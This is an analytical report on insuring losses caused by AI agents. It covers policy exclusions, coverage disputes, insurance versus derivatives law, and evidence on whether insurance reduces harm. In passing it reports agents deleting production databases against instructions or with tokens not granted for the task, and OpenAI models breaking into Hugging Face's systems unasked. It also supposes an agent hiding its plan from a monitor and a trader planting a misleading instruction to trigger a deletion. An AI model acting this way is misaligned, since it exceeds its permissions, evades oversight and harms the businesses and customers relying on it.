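In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. This suggests that partial payment or refusal is common, although the survey includes every kind of AI loss and professionals may remember disputed claims better than routine ones.

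### The new exclusions

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They attach to commercial general liability (CGL) policies, which cover claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of them:

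- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. This broad definition would cover almost any agent built on a language model.

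By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so this number doesn't show how many customers have one. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in August thought wider use would probably follow the rise in filings.

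These exclusions make little difference to a company like PocketOS. The standard CGL policy has excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property since 2001, so it would rarely have paid for a deleted database even without them. The exclusions matter more if an agent changes a machine's settings and injures somebody, or emails a false accusation to a customer.

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is a greater threat to cover for scope breaches. The insurer wrote it for directors' and officers' policies, fiduciary policies, and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which pay when a client claims for faulty professional work. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, which excludes claims arising from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, no matter who used or built it. The exclusion also names promises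 made by a chatbot and failure to adopt adequate AI procedures.

Berkley defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. An email spam filter could meet that definition. If PocketOS had held an E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion, its insurer would have had a strong case for refusing to cover the rental businesses' claims.

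Some insurers narrow their cover less visibly. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that revised definitions can remove cover for AI losses even when a policy has no exclusion with "AI" in its title. Insurers also narrow their policies independently of one another, so a company may hold four policies and find that none covers a particular AI loss.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. Lloyd's of London set a precedent in July 2019, when it ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether cyber losses were covered, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). A similar order for AI would tell companies whether their policies covered AI losses, but it wouldn't oblige any insurer to cover them.

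### Disputes over "arising out of" AI

Most of the new exclusions depend on the phrase "arising out of". Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an insurer relying on that phrase does not have to show that AI was the only cause of a loss. The insurer Hamilton goes further and excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* collects the arguments that favour policyholders. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. Some have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit mixes excluded claims with others that the policy might cover, the insurer must usually defend the whole suit. Courts also resist exclusions so broad that they leave the policyholder with almost no cover.

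Suppose the rental businesses had sued PocketOS for two kinds of carelessness: letting an agent reach a powerful token, and keeping the backups on the same volume as the live data. An engineer's mistyped command could have caused the same loss, so PocketOS could argue that the backup claim has nothing to do with AI. That argument might well get the insurer to pay for PocketOS's legal defence. It is a weaker reason for the insurer to pay damages, because an agent did delete the volume.

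The argument that an AI exclusion leaves a policy empty will get stronger as companies use AI in more of their work. It is already strong for a company whose only product is an AI agent and whose E&O policy excludes every use of AI. A manufacturer with the same exclusion could still make plenty of claims that don't involve AI, at least for now.

Policyholder Pulse also suggests that an AI exclusion added in 2026 implies that a 2023 policy covered AI losses. This could help with injuries that occurred in 2023, but the 2023 policy would not usually cover a new deletion.

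Fenwick writes that cover typically depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology. This applies to the clauses that grant cover, so a discrimination claim falls under one policy and a claim for faulty software under another. The new exclusions depend on the technology instead, and apply to every kind of claim if AI was involved. Under a policy with such an exclusion, a company is covered only if the policy grants cover for that kind of claim and AI was not involved.

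### Whether a company's own agent can be an intruder

Cyber insurers have mostly not followed general liability insurers in excluding AI. Claims Journal reports that they more often clarify how existing wording applies to AI than exclude it. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it.

Many policies define a cyber incident by unauthorised access, but an AI agent can cause a loss after entering a network with permission. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to enter a company's network and repair its weaknesses. The agent exploits one of the weaknesses, moves into connected systems and exposes sensitive data.

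The facts of three incidents give the policyholder arguments of different strength.

| Incident | Access | Case for "unauthorised access" |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | The agent used access it had, against an instruction to freeze changes | Weak |
| PocketOS deletion | The agent used a valid token that nobody had given it for the task | Reasonable |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's models entered another company's systems | Strong for the victim's policy |

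A US Supreme Court case supports the distinction between the first two. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that, despite his improper purpose, he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer crime law, because that part of the system was open to him. The case concerned a criminal statute, and an insurance policy can define access differently, but a court might reason the same way about an agent that misuses its own credentials.

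PocketOS could reply that its agent used credentials from an unrelated file, as an employee might use a password found on a colleague's desk. Its insurer would answer that the token was valid and belonged to PocketOS. Leung and colleagues recorded that standard cyber policies purport to cover tool misuse and privilege abuse, but that is little help in deciding whether a particular claim like this one is covered.

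OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face's systems without its permission, so the access was unauthorised from Hugging Face's point of view. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* notes that Hugging Face's cover would still depend on how its policy defines the triggering event. A policy that requires a malicious person to be behind the event might not pay, since nobody had asked the models to break in.

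Cover for "system failure", an unplanned outage without an attack, might be more useful to PocketOS. Many cyber policies offer it, and it often starts paying after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, which a 30-hour disruption would exceed. But according to Claims Journal, some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

The simplest solution is to define the covered event as an action taken without permission, whether or not the credentials were valid. The sample clause for a database agent does this by making cover depend on whether an authorised person had signed an approval. Morgan Lewis recommends that companies log an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals, which are the records needed to apply such a clause.

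### The line between insurance, a swap and a wager

A contract that pays when an agent exceeds its scope could be insurance, a derivative or a bet. Lawyers tell them apart mainly by three features of insurance. The buyer must have an insurable interest, meaning that the event would harm the buyer. The payout should not exceed the loss under the indemnity principle, although life insurance and some other policies pay fixed sums. The seller must be a licensed or authorised insurer.

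Each US state has its own insurance law, and no single definition of parametric cover applies nationwide. New York's Insurance Law describes insurance as a promise of a benefit that depends on a fortuitous event that would harm a material interest of the insured. An event is "fortuitous" if it is largely beyond either party's control, or if both parties assume it is.

An index contract can meet this definition, which doesn't require the payout to equal the loss. But in 2000 New York's insurance department concluded that a weather derivative was not insurance, because the seller had to pay whether or not the buyer had lost anything. Sellers of parametric policies therefore commonly require the holder to confirm a loss before they pay, and even a brief confirmation moves the contract closer to insurance.

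Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap has covered a payment that depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. That could include ordinary home insurance, so in 2012 the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, created a safe harbour for insurance. A contract qualifies if it passes a test of the product and a test of the seller.

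The product test has three main conditions:

- the holder has an insurable interest and carries the risk throughout the contract
- the holder must prove a loss, and the payment can't exceed the value of the insurable interest
- nobody trades the contract separately from that interest

For a contract to qualify for the insurance safe harbour, its seller must usually be an insurer under state or federal supervision. For some familiar types of insurance, including property and casualty insurance, this is the only requirement. A contract outside the safe harbour is not automatically a swap, but its seller can't be confident that it isn't one.

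If the contract is a swap, states cannot regulate it as insurance. The parties must trade it on a registered exchange unless both are "eligible contract participants", which broadly means they are large or sophisticated. A company qualifies if it has more than $10 million in assets, or a net worth above $1 million if it is managing a business risk. Many small companies that use agents would not qualify.

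**Event contracts.** Prediction markets sell their contracts under these federal rules. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes Framework for Prediction Markets*. Free Writings & Perspectives' *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) reports more than 8,000 contract types in May 2026, up from about 220 in 2021. One reason for this growth is that an exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's prior approval, by certifying that the contract follows the rules.

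According to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, the CFTC can still prohibit a contract if it finds, in a three-step inquiry, that the contract depends on an event, involves a listed activity and is contrary to the public interest. The listed activities are terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and conduct that breaks state or federal law. A 2011 rule banned contracts in these categories without defining the categories or requiring a public-interest finding, and Cahill notes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule caused a dispute.

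On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule amending the 2011 rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The announcement gave no details of its provisions. The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so the old rule applies until at least early February 2027. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would have made the second step depend on what determines a contract's settlement.

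Under that approach, a contract on an agent deleting its own company's database would probably not involve a listed activity. A contract on an agent breaking into another company's computers might involve one, because hacking is a crime. But the main federal offence applies only if someone intentionally accesses a computer, and it is unclear whether anyone does so when an agent breaks in unasked.

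Manipulation may be a bigger obstacle. US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and a single engineer could manipulate a contract on one company's agent by making the agent exceed its scope. An index of incidents at hundreds of companies would be harder to manipulate.

Several states also dispute the CFTC's authority and have tried to apply their gambling laws to prediction markets. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed rules stating that it has exclusive jurisdiction over these contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. A new exchange for AI contracts would therefore face some legal risk under state law even if it followed every federal rule.

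**The United Kingdom.** English courts still rely on *Prudential v Inland Revenue* (1904), which described insurance as a contract to provide a benefit, in return for a premium, if an uncertain event adverse to the insured occurs. A fixed payout can satisfy this test. In 1997 the barrister Robin Potts advised the derivatives industry that a credit default swap, which pays when a borrower defaults, is not insurance if it pays whether or not the buyer suffers a loss. His opinion doesn't bind courts, but the industry has relied on it since.

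A company that sells insurance in Britain without authorisation commits a crime. A company that takes bets needs a different licence, from the Gambling Commission. Since 2007, the winner has been able to enforce a contract in court even if it is a bet. However, the financial regulator banned the sale of binary options to ordinary consumers in 2019, and it could apply the ban to options on an AI agent's behaviour if it decided that they were financial products.

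### Three buyers of the same contract

Suppose a contract pays $100,000 if a database host's records show that PocketOS's agent deleted a live table without a signed approval. PocketOS wants to buy it, and so do a rental business and an unconnected trader.

| Buyer | What the buyer could lose | Likely US treatment | Likely UK treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Its data, working time and income | Insurance if a licensed insurer sells it and the payout depends on a proven loss | Insurance |
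| Rental business | Income from its own bookings | Insurance on the same conditions, up to its own loss | Insurance, if it covers the business's own income |
| Trader | Nothing | A swap, which a small trader can buy only on a registered exchange | A bet, or possibly a binary option |

PocketOS has a clear insurable interest, but the fixed sum would pay it $60,000 more than its hypothetical loss of $40,000, so the contract would fail the federal product test. The insurer could argue that the policy is property insurance and needs to pass only the seller test. That argument would be easier to make if a state regulator had approved the policy as property insurance. The sample clause is safer because the company can't keep more than it lost.

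The rental business could also lose money, though probably much less than $100,000. It should insure its own income from bookings rather than PocketOS's database, because in *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925) the House of Lords held that a man could not insure timber belonging to a company, even though he owned all the company's shares. The business would still need access to PocketOS's approval records to prove that nobody had permitted the deletion.

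No insurer could sell the trader this contract as insurance in New York, because the trader has no interest that the deletion would harm. The trader could buy it as an event contract if an exchange listed it, and so could PocketOS. PocketOS would then be hedging with a swap and wouldn't have to prove a loss, but it would have none of the protections state law gives policyholders.

The classification can also change over time. If PocketOS stopped using agents in the third month of a yearly contract but kept the contract, it would no longer carry the risk and would be in much the same position as the trader. If PocketOS could sell the contract to the trader, the contract would fail the third condition of the product test.

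Some of the technical designs described earlier would raise the same questions. Hu and Chen's specialised insurers would be selling something that looks like insurance. Software can't obtain a state insurance licence, so a licensed company would have to back any AI agent that acted as an insurer. Verifiable Agent Insurance may not be insurance, despite its name, because the supplier deposits its own money to support promises about its own product, which is closer to a warranty.

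### Accidents, expected losses and deliberate acts

Insurance covers losses that are fortuitous, meaning accidental from the policyholder's point of view. Shumaker expects some insurers to argue that an AI loss is not accidental, because the company deployed the AI intentionally.

A February 2026 ruling gives this argument some support. In *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram*, the Delaware Superior Court held that insurers need not defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge ruled this way because the lawsuits described deliberate acts, not accidents. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta purposefully exploited children's psychological vulnerabilities to keep them on its platforms (Malone and O'Neill, *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*,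 2026).

Most courts treat an intended act with an unintended result as an accident. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* says the court in Meta's case acknowledged this rule but applied it narrowly, because Meta had intended the design choices. If other courts took the same approach to every software design, liability insurance for software would cover very little.

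The ruling should still have limited force in a case like PocketOS. Meta allegedly designed its product to produce the behaviour that caused the harm, whereas Crane wanted a routine staging task done and had no use for the deletion. His position is closer to that of an employer whose driver crashes a delivery van. Insurers cover the crash even though the employer intended the delivery.

Frequent breaches are harder to call accidental. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its sessions and the company runs 10,000 sessions a year, the company can expect about 100 breaches a year. It doesn't know when each will happen, but it can budget for them almost as a running cost. The standard commercial general liability policy excludes injury or damage that is "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", though courts usually require more than a known risk before they apply such wording.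 An insurer can avoid this dispute by setting a deductible large enough that the company pays for routine breaches itself.

Leung and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that combine private data, untrusted material and a way to contact outsiders. When an attacker exploits this combination, the loss results from a known weakness as well as from chance. They recommend that the company change the configuration before seeking insurance. None of the products they studied claims to cover the configuration as a risk, although some claim to cover the attacks it makes possible.

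Public policy also limits what insurance can cover. California's Insurance Code bars an insurer from paying for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully, whatever the policy says. New York does not allow insurance against punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. A company that told its agent to copy a competitor's customer list could therefore not pass the cost to an insurer, but one that carelessly gave its agent too much access usually could, since covering carelessness is a main purpose of liability insurance.

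### Whose intention counts

An AI agent may produce text describing a plan, carry the plan out, and hide it from a monitor. A court would probably find that an employee who did this acted intentionally. But the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, and the policy wording about intended harm refers to the insured, so the intention that matters should be that of the people who control the insured company.

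This result favours policyholders, because an agent's apparent intention to delete a database would not make the deletion intentional for its owner, just as an employee's theft doesn't make the employer a thief. It also creates a gap in crime policies, which employers buy to cover theft by staff. The standard form defines an employee as a natural person, so an agent that sends company money to the wrong account would not qualify, and no human thief would be involved either.

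One court has considered whose state of mind counts when software makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the trader using the program had known the price was a mistake. It looked mainly at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had written.

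That reasoning is hard to apply to agents. Nobody at Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS wrote an instruction to delete the volume, and the same model might act differently if it repeated the task. It is more useful to consider separately what each party knew. Anthropic might know how often its models exceed their instructions in tests. Crane knew what task he had set, but wrote that he had no idea what the token could do. A court that combined the two could conclude that the company "knew" something that no one person knew.

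Insurers could settle much of this in the contract. A policy could name the people whose knowledge and intention count, such as the directors and the engineer in charge of the agent, and state that the agent's output is never evidence of the company's intention. The same clause should cover instructions injected by an outsider, because the loss is accidental for the company even though the attacker acts deliberately.

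### Liability decides what there is to insure

A liability policy pays only if the policyholder is liable, so its value depends on how contracts and courts divide responsibility. Insurance Business notes that no existing policy wording specifies whether the developer or the deployer is liable when an agent exceeds its intended limits. Even if a policy did, it would bind only the insurer and its customer, so it couldn't settle the question for anyone else.

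Contracts between companies often settle who bears a loss in the supplier's favour. Suppose PocketOS pays $2,400 a year for its coding tool, and the terms cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The supplier would owe at most $2,400 of the invented $40,000 loss. Even if the supplier had a liability policy worth millions, PocketOS would need first-party cover for the other $37,600.

Some AI developers promise to protect business customers against certain claims, mainly over intellectual property. Leung and colleagues explain that these promises are narrow because developers will not accept open-ended liability for every use of their models. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) covers a report by Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which found that companies using other firms' AI carry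 most of the risk. Testudo has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells insurance to such companies, but the usual contract terms support it.

Courts and tribunals have also held deployers responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

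The drivers who arrived to collect their cars were in the weakest position. They had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic, and courts in the US and England usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. If nobody is liable to the drivers, no liability policy will pay them. They could claim from the rental business that took their booking, or on their own travel insurance.

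New legislation will move some of these losses to developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A producer will be liable for damage from a defect even if it took reasonable care, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. The damage can include destroyed data, but only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use for professional purposes. A person whose AI assistant deletes family photographs may have a claim against its developer, who will want insurance against such claims. A company in PocketOS's position will still depend on its contracts and its own policy.

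## Whether insurance has reduced harm

If an AI agent deletes a database, insurance can cover the owner's costs, but it doesn't undo the missed bookings or lost time. Insurance makes such events rarer only if it changes what companies do beforehand.

Insurers can reduce harm by charging less if a company requires human approval for deletions, making separate backups a condition of cover, inspecting the agent's permissions, or refusing to cover a company whose agents hold account-wide tokens. They also see claims from many companies, so they may notice a common cause before any one company does.

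Insurance can also increase harm. Because of moral hazard, an insured company may skip backups, or run three agents where it would otherwise risk only one. Criminals may also prefer victims whose insurers will pay, a problem known as third-party moral hazard.

### A deployer chooses a safeguard

Suppose the earlier company, which has a 4% chance each year that an agent causes a $1 million loss, could cut that chance to 2% by paying engineers $12,000 a year to approve every destructive command. This would reduce its average loss by $20,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth $8,000 a year more than it costs. The example assumes that the company cares only about its average cost and that the insurer charges exactly the average claim.

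| Cover | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $32,000 | Install it |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $40,000 | $52,000 | Leave it out |
| Full cover priced on the safeguard | $40,000 | $32,000 | Install it |

Insurance sold at a flat price doubles the number of losses. Basing the price on the company's safeguard fixes this, but only by restoring the care the company would have taken without insurance. If a company can pay for its own losses, insurance makes harm less frequent than it would be without insurance only if the insurer knows something about prevention that the company doesn't.

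The result is different if the company can't pay. Suppose it would owe the $1 million to other people but has only $300,000. Without cover, it can lose at most $300,000, so the safeguard saves it only $6,000 a year and isn't worth buying. If it had cover with a lower premium for companies that install the safeguard, it would save $20,000 a year by installing it. But it wouldn't buy that cover voluntarily, because cover plus the safeguard costs $32,000 a year, while going without both costs $12,000 on average. A law or a customer would have to require the insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, describe the same problem among owners of underground fuel tanks. Small firms could escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignored rules requiring safer practices. Insurance could still give them a reason to take care.

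The discount also has to be large enough to justify the safeguard. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, while nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering inspections. On a $40,000 premium, a 25% discount saves $10,000, which is less than the safeguard costs. The company would install it for a 40% discount, which saves $16,000.

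If the insurer has to spend more than $8,000 a year confirming that engineers really review the commands, the checks use up the whole benefit. A deductible avoids the need for checks, but in this example the company would install the safeguard only if the deductible exceeded $600,000.

Even a well-priced policy can increase total harm if it encourages more deployment. Three agents with the safeguard would together cause a loss in about 6% of years, compared with 4% for one agent without it. In the earlier simulation of firms with and without cover, insurance raised AI adoption. A study that counted accidents per task would miss any resulting increase in total harm.

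### Index payouts and the incentive to take care

An index payout doesn't shrink when the holder limits the damage. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database in 4% of years, at a cost of $400,000, and that extra backups costing $5,000 a year would reduce the cost to $50,000. The backups save $14,000 a year on average. Under full indemnity at a flat premium, the insurer gets that saving, so the company doesn't buy the backups. If the contract instead pays a fixed $100,000 for each deletion, the company keeps the saving and buys them. Doherty and Richter's combination of index cover and gap insurance uses this advantage, because only the gap policy depends on the holder's own loss and so weakens the incentive to limit it.

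However, although the fixed payout rewards the company for recovering well, it doesn't preserve the incentive to prevent deletions. Once the company has the backups, each deletion costs it $50,000 and pays it $100,000. Halving the chance of a deletion would then reduce its expected profit by $1,000 a year, plus the cost of the safeguard.

A dishonest company could go further and stage a deletion, then hide the approval. The sample clause removes most of the profit from doing this by capping the payout at the proven loss.

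Companies may also hide events that should trigger a claim. If reporting a $10,000 loss would raise future premiums by $15,000, the company is better off staying quiet. The insurer's records then make the agent look safer than it is, and other customers learn nothing from the failure.

### Traders who profit from a breach

A company that stages a breach risks its own data and customers, but a trader with no connection to the company has neither at stake. The law would stop that trader from buying insurance on the company's database, but not from buying a listed option on it.

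Suppose a trader buys 5,000 options at $2 each, and each pays $100 if a coding agent deletes live data. The trader spends $10,000 and could receive $500,000. If planting a misleading instruction costs another $5,000, the scheme is profitable on average if its chance of working is above 3%, leaving aside the risk of punishment. If the exchange limits each trader to 100 options, that chance must be above 52%. The limit helps only if the exchange can stop one person from trading through several accounts.

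The seller of the options profits if no breach is recorded. That could lead the seller to pay for better security, but also to pay a victim to keep quiet. Other companies might treat a rise in the option's price as a warning about a dangerous model, although it could also mean that somebody was preparing an attack.

Ransomware criminals, who demand money to restore a victim's data, already have a reason to care whether the victim is insured. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI, and that insurance can't replace the police.

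### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurance pricing can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana to compare leaks from 1990 to 2003.

US federal rules introduced in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. All three states set up public funds that provided this cover for a small flat fee, typically $100 a tank per year, whether the tank was old steel or new fibreglass. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

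Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. One insurer's 2004 rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the premium savings from a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300 in present value, while the tank cost at most about $3,000 extra. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975 at any price.

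| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

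Selection is unlikely to explain the result. Almost every owner used the public fund while it was available, and every owner in Michigan lost access to it at once. Federal technical standards became stricter during the 1990s, but in all three states. Station closures don't explain the difference either, because the share of facilities still active fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois.

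Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, since a leak raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. But hiding a leak was risky because inspectors tested for leaks when an owner removed a tank, buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a site, and the federal penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day.

The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had more room to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, which is still a large effect but implies about 2,000 leaks prevented over eight years instead of more than 3,000.

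The study compares risk-based premiums with a flat fee, so it can't show whether either is better than no insurance. Tank risks are also unusually easy to price because an insurer can check a tank's age and material, and corrosion works the same way every year.

### Monitored drivers and anaesthetists

Vehicle telematics devices record how someone drives, which lets insurers price behaviour directly. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a US insurer whose customers could accept temporary monitoring in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to join, so comparing monitored drivers with everybody else would have exaggerated the benefit. Jin and Vasserman instead compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to account for other changes. People drove about 30% more safely while they were monitored. Because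 the improvement depended on monitoring, new traffic laws are unlikely to explain it.

An insurer that monitored agents for only the first month of a policy might see a similar temporary improvement, because a company could restrict its agent's permissions until the month was over. Continuous monitoring would avoid this, but the company would have to share much more data.

In the Closed Claims Project, according to Trout and colleagues, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential files on past claims to find out what was going wrong in anaesthesia and develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted the practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

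The tenfold fall in death rates is a far larger improvement than Michigan's, but there was no comparison group. Monitoring equipment, drugs and training all improved over the same period, and professional standards made some of the equipment routine. The project probably helped, since it identified which failures were killing patients, but how much of the fall it caused is unknown. Selection is a smaller concern, because the death rates cover patients in general, not just those of the safest insured doctors.

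Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. This is weaker evidence, because the share can fall without any decline in serious injuries. For example, if serious claims stayed at 56 while other claims rose from 44 to 119, the serious share would fall to 32%.

For AI agents, the project's method may be more useful than its mortality figures. Insurers don't need accurate premiums to learn from claims. If 20 claim files each showed that an agent had found a powerful token in an unrelated file, insurers could warn every customer to move its tokens, but the claim files would have to record the cause.

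### What cyber insurers' results prove

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, and researchers disagree about whether it has reduced harm. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write that cyber insurance encourages companies to strengthen their defences and so reduces cyber risk across society, but they don't measure the effect. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that it has done little to improve security.

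In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn which safeguards worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff write that most insurers instead set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers ask in questionnaires whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but a company can answer yes and still have old accounts without it. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

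Trout and colleagues reply with data on loss ratios, which are claims and the cost of handling them divided by premiums. They rank the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups and report that the best quarter of these groups had loss ratios that were on average 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the ranking widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They conclude that careful choice of customers, required safeguards and advice on prevention all made a difference.

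These figures don't establish that insurers prevented attacks. The groups are ranked by loss ratio, so the best quarter has lower ratios than the rest by definition. Even if all 20 groups were equally skilled, five would rank in the best quarter each year through luck. Loss ratios also depend on prices. If two insurers each pay $50 million in claims, but one collects $100 million in premiums and the other $70 million, their loss ratios are 50% and 71%, although their customers suffered the same losses. An insurer can also improve its ratio by refusing to cover a vulnerable hospital, which leaves the hospital just as vulnerable.

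Trout and colleagues' other evidence is a survey of German businesses, which they take from Allianz Commercial, a seller of cyber insurance. Losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. If both groups started with comparable losses, the insured companies ended with about half the losses they would have had if their losses had grown as fast as those across the economy.

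This comparison is more direct evidence about harm than the loss ratios are, but selection could explain much of it. Insurers turn away companies with weak security, and companies that buy cover may already be more careful. Larger companies are also more likely to face strict security laws. If the survey counts only what insurers paid, policy limits could produce the same pattern. For example, if a company's loss grew from $1 million to $3.5 million under a $1.7 million limit, the total loss would rise by 250% but the insured part by only 70%.

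The sceptics Schwarcz and Wolff don't have a comparison group either, so they can't rule out that ransomware would have grown even faster without insurance. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which has probably stopped some attacks. The evidence supports a modest benefit from particular requirements better than it supports either a large benefit from cyber insurance or none.

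### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a better incentive than most auditors to judge risks well, because insurers pay when they judge badly. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and whose standards later became part of electrical codes. They want insurers to do something similar for AI agents by requiring regular tests, updating the standards quickly and pooling data on failures. Trout's employer sells such a standard and would benefit if insurers did this.

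In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) also expect premiums tied to safety standards to encourage responsible development, but they rely more on changes in the law. They propose compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for certain harms, meaning that a company would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, the Institute for Law & AI explains that a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for, so insurance alone won't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

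Abraham and Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars have exaggerated how well insurers can regulate their customers' behaviour. Schwarcz and Wolff extend this argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They argue that insurers lack data on most AI failures, can't easily assess a company's systems, and don't know which safeguards work best. Brokers and customers also prefer light checks, so an insurer that investigates thoroughly may lose business to one that doesn't.

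Insurers may even prevent people from learning about failures. Schwarcz and Wolff write that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. Trout and colleagues accept that this happens. They also blame competition for insurers' reluctance to share data, and note that major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. The two sides therefore agree about much of what went wrong in cyber insurance, but disagree about whether AI insurers will cooperate sooner.

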